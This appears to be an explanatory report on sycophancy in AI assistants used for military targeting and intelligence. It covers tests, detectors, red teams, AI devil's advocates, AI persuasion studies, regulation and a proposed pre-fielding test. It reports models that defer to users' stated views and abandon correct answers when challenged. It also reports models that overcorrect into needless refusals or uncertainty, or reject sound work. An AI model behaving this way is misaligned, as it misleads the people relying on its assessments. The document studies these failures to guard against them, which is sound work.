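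Suppose all three answers are "military" and all three are wrong. The lorries are carrying flour for a relief agency, which has rented an old army depot since the spring. The database still lists the depot as military, and the drivers have switched off their headlights for fear of drones. Each answer cites the depot and the headlights. The officer changed only her stated opinion between prompts, so the test could not reveal a mistake in the report, which stayed the same. More repeats would give her more wrong answers, and she might well feel surer than if she had never run the test. A paired-prompt test could have missed the reportedly outdated record for the school at Minab in the same way.

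*SWAY* also tests a version in which the model runs the comparison itself. Ten worked examples teach the model to state, before it concludes, what the user's view suggests, what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite, and what it would answer if it ignored the user. This reduced sycophancy to near zero in most of the six models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence. The method saves the officer time, but she sees only the model's account of how it would have answered. She would need separate sessions to see its actual answers.

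### Why "Are you sure?" is a poor substitute

Pushing back on an answer takes ten seconds, so officers are likely to try it before more elaborate tests. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) measured how often models switched to a counterargument. A casually confident rebuttal persuaded them 84.5% of the time, and they switched only 17.1 percentage points more often when their first answer was wrong than when it was right. These figures imply that models abandoned at least about two-thirds of their right answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) also found that models gave too much weight to opposing advice.

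The result may depend on how much the model can reason before it answers. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that an empty challenge can prompt genuine self-correction if the model can write at length first.

The most reliable method in *Challenging the Evaluator* was to start a new session and frame the task as an evaluation, which gave a difference of 24.6 points. The officer would present both readings of the convoy, without saying which is hers, and ask which one the reports support better.

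### Going to the source

In the flour convoy case, the officer needs to check the reports themselves. She asks the assistant, "What would show that this convoy is civilian, and do any of these reports cover it?" The assistant might reply that relief agencies usually notify armed forces of their routes and that none of the attached reports includes such notices. The officer then calls the office that receives the notices.

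The assistant only lists places to look, and the telephone call tests the conclusion, so even a sycophantic assistant can help. Asking the assistant takes a few minutes, but verifying may take most of the 45 minutes in the review staff example, or several hours if an aircraft has to take another look.

The evidence suggests the officer shouldn't rely on the assistant to choose facts that contradict her view. In the Princeton number puzzle, random examples helped people more than examples a chatbot had chosen to disprove their hypothesis. The officer could therefore open two or three random reports that the assistant didn't cite. She should also read the original of any passage it quotes, in case the assistant invented the quotation or left out a following sentence that changes its meaning.

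If the officer finds new evidence, she may want the assistant to revise its assessment, and how she presents the evidence can matter. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models a relevant text after the models had answered a question wrongly. The models corrected between 54% and 64% of their mistakes on average when the text was labelled as a reference note, and between 40% and 56% when the same text began with "I think". The officer should give the assistant a relief agency's notice as a document with its origin shown, rather than describe it from memory.

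This check fails if the source is out of date or nobody recorded the decisive fact. For example, the relief agency may have sent its notice to a different headquarters.

### A second officer with a separate prompt

A colleague who hasn't heard the first officer's view can read the reports, write her own judgment and ask the assistant her own question in a new session. The two then compare their answers. This roughly doubles the staff time, perhaps 15 minutes for a short file.

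If each officer is wrong in 30 of 100 cases and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in 42 cases, including 21 of the first officer's 30 mistakes. The comparison works even if the assistant always defers, because the two assessments will differ whenever the officers do. But if the second officer has adopted the first one's view in half the cases, perhaps at the morning briefing, the comparison will expose only about 10 of the 30 mistakes. Rank matters too, because a captain who knows what the colonel thinks is not an independent check.

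The evidence for this check is mostly indirect. TechTarget recommends using a different prompt author or a different model to build the opposing case, but this is advice, not a test result. Noshin and colleagues studied Reddit users, some of whom pretended to be someone else when they questioned ChatGPT. An officer working alone could do the same, though Dubois and colleagues found that rephrasing a view in the third person had little effect.

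### Detecting sycophancy from the text alone

The lawyer and the commander often receive an AI assessment without the prompt, so they can't easily repeat the question. An automatic detector would help them if it could recognise sycophancy from the answer alone.

In August 2026, Jiang, Li and colleagues tried to build a test for sycophancy in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*. They asked 17 models whether each of 600 everyday choices was good or bad, 30 times per choice, and kept the cases in which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. In a new conversation, the user then stated the opposite preference without giving a reason. If the model changed sides, the researchers counted a "preference-induced stance reversal". Reversal rates ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral 7B. Reversals were more common on topics such as education (39%) than on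 health (13%) or the environment (7%).

They then told the models not to mention the user's preference and trained detectors on the answers alone. The detector with the highest average accuracy was right 64.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its average AUROC was 70.1%, so it scored a sycophantic answer higher than a sound one in about 70% of random pairs. All the detectors performed close to chance on GPT-5.6-Luna. Asking another language model whether an answer was sycophantic worked less well than the best trained detectors, though the two models used as judges were small and old.

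Jiang and colleagues give no separate false-alarm rate. If the detector is equally accurate on sycophantic and sound answers, it wrongly flags about 35% of the sound ones. Suppose 12% of 1,000 answers are sycophantic, the overall reversal rate for the GPT models. The detector would flag about 78 of the 120 sycophantic answers and 311 of the 880 sound ones, so only one alarm in five would be correct. It would pass the other 42 sycophantic answers to the commander as sound.

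Detection is harder on models the detector was not trained on. One type of detector's average AUROC fell from 66.7% to 59.5% when it was tested on an unfamiliar family of models. Broader training may help, since in a separate test a detector trained on nine open models reached 79.5% on GPT models. But the answers in these tests all concerned everyday advice, and nobody knows how the detectors would perform on intelligence assessments.

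The researchers labelled their training data using what was effectively a paired-prompt test. A headquarters that can still question the model can run the same test instead of guessing from the wording. Attaching the prompt to every assessment would be simpler for the lawyer and the commander.

### Why "be critical" brings objections on demand

An officer could add a one-line standing instruction, such as "Be critical and don't just agree with me", which takes no extra time. But the instruction gives the model no information about the convoy. It makes the model more likely to object, much as a lower threshold makes a classifier more likely to nominate targets. A model told to find faults will usually report some even if the assessment is sound.

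How much an objection is worth depends on a ratio:

factor = (share of wrong assessments it objects to) / (share of sound assessments it objects to)

*RPCBench* (2026) gives an example of models that object rarely but accurately. It tested 11 models on 400 pairs of requests for recommendations, with one request in each pair based on a flawed premise. The models identified the flaw in 49.45% of the flawed requests and wrongly objected to only 0.55% of the sound ones. An objection therefore multiplied the odds of a flaw by about 90, while the absence of one only halved them. If an instruction to be critical raised those rates to 80% and 40% (invented figures), the models would catch many more flaws, but each objection would only double the odds. An officer who received objections to 40% of her sound assessments would soon stop reading the objections.

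*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) measured this overcorrection. It gave models questions together with a user's wrong belief, then added an instruction to avoid sycophancy. In several settings, the instruction made models switch less often from a right answer to the user's wrong one, by up to 6.5 percentage points. But with reasoning switched off, it also turned 21.8% of DeepSeek's correct answers and 20.9% of Doubao's into expressions of uncertainty. Qwen changed far less. Before a strike, a needless "I can't tell" is safer than a false agreement, but it leaves the operator without a correct answer the model could have given.

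Asking a model for more criticism can also lead it to reject sound work, as research on software shows. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct programs when they had to judge the code, justify the verdict and propose a fix. The paper recommends running both the original program and the proposed fix, then comparing the results. A military staff can't fight the same battle twice to compare two plans, but it can check a model's objection against the original source before acting on it.

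Telling a model not to be sycophantic can backfire. In *SWAY*'s tests, this instruction made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and Claude Haiku 4.5 more inclined to disagree with the user regardless. It helped least when users sounded most certain.

Developers meet the same difficulty when they try to train sycophancy out of a model. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its answers under pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, it gave way 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also became about 50 points less likely to correct a mistake when shown good evidence. On a different set of questions, the same kind of training improved both resistance to pressure and correction of mistakes. An officer whose model had become less likely to correct its mistakes could send it the relief agency's notice and still be told that the convoy was military.

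The wording of a challenge may affect whether a model keeps a correct answer. In a small test of 20 correct answers per model, *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 abandoned four when asked "Are you sure?" It abandoned none when its reasoning was criticized without a claim that the answer was wrong. An operator may therefore do better to ask "Which step from the headlights to the ammunition is weakest?" than to say "Be critical".

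An officer can check whether an assistant instructed to be critical raises useful objections by giving it a few old assessments that she knows were sound and a few that she knows were wrong. If it objects to both kinds about equally often, its objections don't help her distinguish sound assessments from wrong ones. A headquarters should run this test before making the instruction permanent, particularly as users in Naveed and Fain's experiment gave lower ratings to the persona that challenged them most.

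## Red teams, devil's advocates and AI challengers

An officer who tests her assistant's advice has to suspect it first, and she may not suspect an answer she already believes. Armed forces have long tried to get round this by giving the doubting to someone else. A red team is a group whose job is to attack a plan, an assessment or a system in order to find its faults. A devil's advocate is a person or program that argues against the favoured view without necessarily believing the argument. (AI companies also use red teams to attack a model before its release, but a headquarters red team attacks plans and assessments.)

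A language model can now act as a red team or devil's advocate at almost no cost. It might counterbalance an assistant that agrees too readily, but it could also talk an officer out of a correct view.

### How a red team reviews a plan

Suppose a brigade staff plans to seize the bridge at dawn, still believing that the battalion hidden in the wood has left. The commander picks three officers who had no part in the planning. They list the plan's assumptions, look up the evidence for each, and ask what would happen if that assumption were false. They find little evidence that the battalion has left beyond a half-empty vehicle park, and they recommend flying a drone over the wood before midnight. The operations officer must either order the flight or explain in writing why he won't.

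The review would be weaker if the operations officer had chosen the three officers himself, because officers whose careers depend on him have a reason to go easy on his plan. It would also be weaker if they saw only the finished plan, because they could check its logic but wouldn't discover how thin the evidence about the barracks was. If the staff used a language model, the red team needs the prompts too.

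The red team also has to report early, since a report that arrives after the attack has begun can only help to explain what went wrong. Under US Army doctrine, a headquarters should spend about a third of the available time on its own plan and leave the rest to the units that will carry it out. With 12 hours until the attack, the staff has four hours to plan. If the red team reports after one hour, the staff can still choose another approach to the bridge. If it reports after three and a half hours and changing the plan takes two more, the units lose an hour and a half of their eight, and the commander might reasonably reject a sound objection.

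Without the duty to answer, the operations officer could dismiss the red team's concern without considering it. He may still be right to refuse the flight, perhaps because he needs his only drone elsewhere, but the duty means he has to think about the wood first.

### Israel's review department

Israeli military intelligence has a permanent body of reviewers. According to Al Majalla, the directorate set it up in 1974 to check and contradict the assessments of other branches, as a commission had recommended after Israel failed to foresee the attack of October 1973. Its nickname, Ifha Mistabra, is an Aramaic phrase meaning "the opposite turned out to be true."

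*Intelligence Supervision*, a book review from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), summarises a 2023 history of the department. Reviewers have difficulty challenging many assessments because they are too vague or combine several claims. A reviewer can do little with "the battalion may have left" until it is restated as a claim they can look for evidence against, such as "the battalion has left, 80%".

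Confrontation can also make reviewers less effective. The department's founding idea was to shake analysts' confidence, which strained relations with them. Analysts can exclude reviewers they resent from everyday discussions, and the reviewers then miss facts they need for a competent objection. The history recommends combining confrontation with dialogue.

It also reports that the department was more effective when the head of military intelligence trusted the department's head. This is hard to interpret, because trust may make a chief listen more to a reviewer, but he may also trust the reviewer because the reviewer seldom contradicts him on anything important.

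The department has sometimes been right without influencing decisions. Before the 2006 war in Lebanon, it argued that Hezbollah had Iranian anti-ship missiles, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devils advocacy and cyber security*. Naval intelligence disagreed, so the crew of an Israeli warship had not switched on its anti-missile system when Hezbollah fired an anti-ship missile.

The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report that, in the weeks before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the head of the unit four times challenged the belief that Hamas was deterred. He sent notes to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, made the case at an annual assessment meeting, and repeated it the next day in front of the head of military intelligence.

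His access was about as good as possible, but his argument was strategic. He thought Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and Hamas's rival, the Palestinian Authority, was recovering. The quoted parts don't describe how Hamas would attack, and they come from a letter he wrote in December, after the attack.

Other people had the details. Fabian reports in *Gaza Division intel officer on October 7 formally dismissed from the IDF* that a signals-intelligence unit issued a dossier on 19 September about Hamas training for a large-scale invasion. A non-commissioned officer in the unit warned several officers by email of an attack. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer, whom the army has since dismissed, called her warnings "completely imaginary".

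A former head of the review department thinks a strategic warning must draw on all sources rather than a few raw reports, according to The Cipher Brief's *One year later lessons from Israels October 7 intelligence failures*. The article also blames a hierarchy that suppressed dissent and gave too little respect to women and junior staff.

The department's successes and failures are hard to count because the known cases come from disasters that people investigated afterwards. A fair assessment would need a list of all its challenges, including the wrong ones, because a reviewer who predicts war every year will eventually be right but may be ignored by then.

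Ynetnews' *Three years after Oct. 7, IDF changes as Hamas, Hezbollah endure* reports the army's claim that military intelligence now gives minority assessments more prominence and reassuring indicators less weight. The second change addresses people's tendency to accept evidence because it is comfortable, which also makes them vulnerable to false agreement from a model. The army's description of its own culture is weak evidence that the culture has changed, and how it handles the next real warning will be a better test.

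### American and British attempts

American intelligence considered creating a similar body but never did. Marchio (2023) explains in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* that William Colby, the director of central intelligence, wanted an automatic challenge to the consensus because American analysts had also failed to foresee the war. His staff interviewed intelligence managers and wrote a proposal in November 1974.

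Most of the managers opposed a permanent devil's advocate. They thought analysts and their supervisors should question judgments at every stage of drafting, and pointed out that some papers had very tight deadlines. Critics also objected that a devil's advocate drifts towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knows he is playing a part. One official asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an objection that the agency had no grounds for accepting.

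The bridge plan suggests an answer to that last question. The commander can act on advice to "fly a drone over the wood", whereas a warning that "the battalion might still be there" only worries him.

Some of the managers accepted a devil's advocate for cases where a mistake would do serious harm, and many strikes would meet that condition. But according to the proposal, managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have any real effect. Marchio thinks the failed attempt nevertheless encouraged later efforts, including the Red Cell the CIA set up after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

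In 2004, the US Army opened the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, a school for red teams, at Fort Leavenworth. It taught officers to challenge plans in their own headquarters, using exercises such as the premortem, in which staff members imagine that their plan has failed and each writes down why. The Army closed the school in 2021.

Britain's Ministry of Defence relied on a written red-teaming guide from its doctrine centre, which published a new edition, the *Red Teaming Handbook*, in 2021. Any staff can use the techniques, but a handbook doesn't provide a headquarters with reviewers or require a commander to answer them. There is little public evidence that either the school or the handbook improved real plans.

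### Assigned dissent and sincere dissent

Laboratory research on devil's advocates is more encouraging than this history. In a 1990 meta-analysis of decision-making experiments, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised a recommendation than when they received only an expert's recommendation. Much of this research used students and business problems, so its conditions were very different from those in a wartime headquarters.

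In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that included someone who truly disagreed with groups in which someone played the role of dissenter. Sincere dissent led people to produce more solutions, and more original ones, than role-played dissent. The researchers measured the quantity and quality of ideas, so their results don't show which groups would have made fewer factual errors.

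Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, review reasons why assigning someone to dissent works less well than hoped. Devil's advocates often have no real disagreement to express, they risk isolation if they challenge powerful people, and they can't speak for colleagues who keep their doubts to themselves.

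Role-played dissent can easily become a ritual. If a devil's advocate objects to every plan, the commander can learn only from the content of his objections. A staff that expects an objection can prepare a reply before hearing it and then record that the plan survived a challenge. Sincere dissent can also go unheeded, as the non-commissioned officer's warnings about Hamas did.

Intelligence agencies also teach analysts structured techniques for questioning their own work. In analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts list the possible explanations, compare each piece of evidence with all of them, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, tested the method on 50 analysts who estimated probabilities from a set of evidence. Those who had been trained in the method and used it were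 slightly less accurate than those who used no particular method.

A statistical correction worked much better. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, and the average error fell by 61%. A headquarters could do something similar by collecting written probabilities from several officers before they discuss a case, though averaging won't remove an error that all the officers share.

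An unreviewed doctoral dissertation reports a large benefit from adversarial questioning. Its 156 participants worked on military cyber-intelligence tasks with adversarial questioning, alternative scenarios, aids to probabilistic reasoning or no intervention. Adversarial questioning raised decision accuracy by 13 percentage points, or 1.3 standard deviations. If scores followed a normal distribution, the average person in that group would have outperformed about 90% of the control group.

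Few interventions in decision research have effects that large, and the four groups would have had only 39 people each if they were split evenly. The study is worth repeating by another team, preferably with serving analysts, but a headquarters shouldn't base its plans on the result yet.

### Language models that dissent in a group

A language model can generate objections while people are still making up their minds, without the career risks that a human devil's advocate takes.

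Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested this by asking 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three candidates for an academic post. Everyone saw the same four facts about each candidate, and each member also had two facts that the others lacked. Each member's own facts pointed to a different candidate, so the group had to pool them. A headquarters has the same problem when one analyst knows that a compound now contains a school and the planner doesn't.

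In some groups, GPT-5 followed the conversation and scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate. If the highest score was above 70, it wrote a message. The devil's advocate messages suggested another candidate when people seemed to be agreeing too quickly. The model had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it could not identify the right answer in advance.

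Without the model, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) agreed unanimously on the best candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (56.5%) when the model wrote to the whole group and the same number when it wrote to each member privately.

The devil's advocate may not have caused the improvement, because the experiment tested all three interventions together. Groups that received public messages mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 for groups on their own, but summaries or prompts could have caused that difference. The model also more than quadrupled the odds of a unanimous vote of any kind. A devil's advocate would likely delay agreement, so the other interventions probably helped some groups settle their differences.

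The members of those groups were equals. Lee and colleagues studied rank by putting 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors decided at the end whether the junior deserved a bonus. Each group chose a team leader and a contractor, and the instructions gave the seniors and the junior different preferences. In one version, an AI posted a question or counterargument after every eight turns of discussion.

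Across the experiment, about 80% of decisions matched what the seniors wanted, which isn't surprising given that they outnumbered the junior three to one. But some seniors admitted ignoring the AI or giving its words less weight because it was not a person. The juniors were more satisfied with the decision when the AI argued against the majority, though they felt no safer speaking up. Neither task had a correct answer, so the study can't show whether the AI improved the decisions.

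Another version let the junior send objections to the AI in private. The AI reworded them and posted them as its own, mixed with its counterarguments, to protect the junior by hiding who had dissented. But juniors' ratings of psychological safety fell by about 1.4 points on a seven-point scale. Several said they felt ignored after the AI put forward their ideas.

The result suggests that collecting doubts anonymously through a chatbot is risky for a headquarters. A lieutenant who has seen tracks leading into the wood has evidence that the AI lacks. If the colonel takes her report for another objection generated by the AI, he may dismiss it along with the rest.

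Too much dissent can also tire people out. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant felt less alone when an AI devil's advocate joined in, but another thought the group might as well save its energy if the outcome would be the same either way. The paper suggests, as a hypothesis, that moderate challenge improves decisions but too much overloads the group.

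### Two models arguing before a human judge

A lone challenger can make claims that nobody contests. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides and a person decides between them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), people with existing opinions judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They were up to about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser. People who started with sceptical views also improved, but less.

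An earlier experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect. Judges answered questions about a story they had not read, and got 88% right after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debating models had the text, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. Those models are now long out of date, but a headquarters could still check quotations in the same way.

In that experiment, the story contained the answer, but military reports may not. In the flour convoy case, both models could quote the outdated database accurately and never mention the relief agency. Debate also requires one model to defend the wrong answer as well as it can, which becomes more dangerous as models get better at persuasion.

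### Talking a commander out of a correct view

AI is better at persuasion than skilled people, at least in written conversations about politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first of four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

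The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further than they did. Across the first two experiments, 48% of people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group.

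The AI seems to have won by writing more. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters given extra coaching.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' sense that the other side had made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

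Suppose an officer has to answer a yes-or-no question and is right with probability p. A challenger makes her abandon a right answer with probability x and a wrong one with probability y. Her accuracy then changes by:

change = (1 − p)y − px

Suppose an officer is right with probability p, and a challenger changes her mind with probability x when she is right and y when she is wrong. The challenger helps only if y/x is greater than p/(1 − p). If the officer is right 60% of the time, the challenger has to be more than 1.5 times as likely to change her mind when she is wrong as when she is right. If she is right 90% of the time, it has to be more than 9 times as likely.

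| Officer right before the challenge | Right answers abandoned (x) | Wrong answers abandoned (y) | Officer right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 48% | 50% |
| 60% | 20% | 50% | 68% |
| 90% | 20% | 50% | 77% |

(The first row borrows the 48% from the persuasion study for both kinds of answer. The other figures are invented.)

In the first row, the challenger is equally persuasive whether the officer is right or wrong, and it lowers her accuracy from 60% to 50%. By this measure it does more harm than an assistant that always agrees with her, which would have left her accuracy unchanged. In the second and third rows, the same challenger makes a mediocre judge more accurate and a good one less accurate.

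The persuasion study can't provide real values for x and y, because its policy questions had no correct answers. A true belief about a battalion may be easier to defend than an opinion about a policy. The study's participants were also members of the public chatting with strangers, whereas a commander has staff officers and can demand evidence. The West Point cadets seldom switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice, although that AI gave them no arguments.

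Among people the researchers surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a commander could call off a necessary attack, or order a mistaken one, within an hour of the argument, before the effect had faded.

A headquarters could limit the challenger to three claims, each with a source. This may not make false claims easier to recognise, but it leaves fewer to check. If each check takes five minutes, the staff needs 15 minutes for three claims and more than three hours for 37. The commander should also check the evidence behind an objection before he changes his mind. If the challenger says there are vehicles in the wood and a drone finds none, he should go by what the drone found, however persuasive the argument was.

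### A red team that uses the planners' model

Reviewers have good reason to use AI themselves. INSS describes an Israeli department that is far smaller than the organisation it reviews, and the gap grows as more data comes in. A language model could help a few officers read much more of it. But if they use the same model as the planners, it may make the same mistakes for both.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Errors were substantially more correlated between models that came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors.

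Suppose the planners' model gives the wrong answer to 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions. A reviewing model with the same error rate and independent errors would contradict it on 16 of those 20. If the reviewing model repeated three-quarters of the first model's errors, it would contradict only five. The same model with the same prompt might contradict almost none, and the red team would report finding no fault.

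The most accurate reviewer isn't always the most useful. Suppose one candidate for the job is wrong on 15 of the 100 questions, including 12 that the planners' model also gets wrong. It exposes eight mistakes and raises three false objections. A second candidate is wrong on 25, but only seven of them overlap with the planners' errors. It exposes 13 mistakes at the price of 18 false objections. Before a strike the extra five may be worth the checking, while for routine reports they probably aren't. (All these figures are invented.)

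Choosing a model from another developer is therefore a sensible precaution, and Maven's suppliers now include several developers. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues that armed forces which rely on common AI architectures lose the variety of judgment they need to recognise deception and surprise. It calls for military academies to teach officers the habit of contesting advice. The argument is theoretical and based on Clausewitz, but the correlated errors give it some support.

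A different model won't help much if the red team pastes in the planners' conclusion along with the reports. Even if the red team leaves the conclusion out, the model can only suggest that the vehicles are in the wood, and somebody still has to send the drone to check.

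## Rules, testing before use, and training

Checks such as sending a drone over the wood or asking a model the same question twice happen only if somebody in the headquarters decides they are worth the trouble. Rules could make such checks compulsory. Most existing rules require a person to take responsibility for the use of force but do not specify what that person has to check.

### The American directive and its gap

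The best-known rule is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It binds the department but not the CIA, as the Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must also perform reliably under realistic conditions.

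Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that the directive fails to cover decision-support systems. They think this software has escaped scrutiny because a person still orders the strike, so human judgment seems intact. In their view, the software has already shaped the decision by then. A commander who receives three courses of action, for example, is unlikely to pick a fourth that the software left out.

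The boundary is not entirely clear. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes cueing targets to an operator and prioritizing selected targets. The directive therefore covers software that does this inside a missile battery, but generally not a headquarters assistant that does much the same. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that connects sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right.

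That would extend the testing requirement to systems like Maven, but testers would still have to decide what counts as realistic. Just as realistic conditions for a missile include dust and jamming, those for a language-model assistant should include senior officers who have already made up their minds, to test whether its answers shift to agree with them.

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon a chance to close the gap by requiring it to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a senator had asked how the new version would deal with targeting recommendations from decision-support systems. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to be public yet.

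NSPM-11 applies to AI across the national security agencies, including software that only gives advice, and requires it to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Steerability means being able to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. An assistant that adopts every view an officer states could look steerable unless the tester makes accuracy one of the objectives.

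The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April without releasing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the text tells the military not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It makes commanders responsible for what happens in their area whatever tools they use. It also describes future systems in which AI will initiate actions and humans will monitor them.

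The doctrine suggests using AI to compare data from several sensors and corroborate it. A language model could do this badly if it had already read the officer's conclusion, because it might only reflect her view back to her.

### What other governments have agreed

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, expressly covers decision-support systems. Defense and Munitions reported that 47 states had endorsed it. The declaration isn't legally binding, but these states undertake to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and mitigate the risk of automation bias.

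Training against automation bias addresses only part of the sycophancy problem, because an officer who reached a conclusion before the model repeated it won't think she is relying on the model.

The United Nations talks cover only autonomous weapons. During 2025, a group of government experts worked on a draft that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group later agreed on elements of a possible instrument without deciding its legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Even a strict treaty based on this work would not cover an assistant that only advises an officer, because such an assistant does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

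In November 2026, a conference in Geneva gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". The United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

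Britain's main rule is a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. NATO adopted principles of responsible use in 2021 and updated its AI strategy in 2024. China set out its position on military AI in a 2021 paper for the UN talks. The Chinese military newspaper's article warning about sycophancy this June did not have the force of an order.

| Rule | Binding? | Covers software that only advises? | What it requires of the human check |
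|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Within the Pentagon | Only as part of a weapon | Judgment over the use of force |
| NSPM-11 | On US agencies | Yes | Accountable commanders, trained users |
| US targeting doctrine | On US forces, with room for exceptions | Yes | Caution about over-reliance |
| Political Declaration | No | Yes | Training against automation bias |
| UN draft on autonomous weapons | Undecided | No | Judgment and control over the weapon |
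| British directive | Within the ministry | Yes | Users who understand the system's outputs |
| NATO principles | Politically, not legally | Yes | Clear human responsibility |
| Chinese position paper | No | In general terms | Human control of weapons |

None of these documents is known to address a model's tendency to agree with its user. Several deal with over-reliance, directly or through training.

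### A test for sycophancy before fielding

A test for sycophancy needs military questions with known answers. Old exercises are a good source because the staff who ran them know, for example, where they placed an enemy battalion. Questions about famous battles work poorly because the model's training data probably included accounts of them. Some test cases should contain reports that don't settle the question, so that the right answer is "can't tell". Testers should give the assistant the same instructions, documents and memory settings that officers will use.

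For each file, the tester first asks a neutral question, then repeats it with a stated view that may be right or wrong. The view comes from a lieutenant, a colonel or someone of no stated rank, who either suspects it or is certain of it. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 versions, plus the neutral one. She includes correct views to catch a model that avoids sycophancy by contradicting everybody.

Next, the tester challenges each answer three times without offering new evidence. If the model gives up 10% of its remaining correct answers each time, 90% remain after the first challenge and 73% after all three. Finally, she gives the model a document that settles the question, because a model that has learned to resist pressure may also resist evidence, as happened in one of Ma and colleagues' training experiments.

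The pass mark can come from the earlier formula for how much an agreeing answer is worth. Suppose the model reads the reports correctly 80% of the time, and a headquarters wants its agreement to at least triple the odds that the officer is right. The probability s that the model agrees regardless must then satisfy:

[s + 0.8(1 − s)] / [s + 0.2(1 − s)] ≥ 3

This gives s ≤ 0.09, so the model may defer in at most about 9% of cases.

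To measure s, the tester takes 300 files that the model reliably answers correctly when nobody states a view, and counts how often stating a wrong view changes the answer. If the pass mark is 18 changes or fewer, a model that defers 9% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing, while one that defers 4% of the time has about a 97% chance. To give the same protection, a test with 50 files would have to fail a model for a single change, so the model that defers 4% of the time would have an 87% chance of failing.

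The pass mark should apply separately to each combination of rank and confidence. A model that deferred to lieutenants 1% of the time and to colonels 15% of the time would average 8% and pass, even though its rate for colonels was too high. The tester should also report results for harder files, where the model's neutral answers vary, because staffs most want advice on these cases.

The full set has 3,900 prompts, not counting any pushback. At ten seconds each, a computer could run them one after another in about 11 hours, so testers could easily repeat the test after every model update. Writing the files would take much more work. The testers would have to keep them secret and replace some regularly, because a developer who had seen them could train a model to pass.

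No military or test body is publicly known to run such a test before fielding a system, though classified tests may exist. The UK AI Security Institute's experiments on question wording measured sycophancy in commercial models, not in a military assistant with its own documents.

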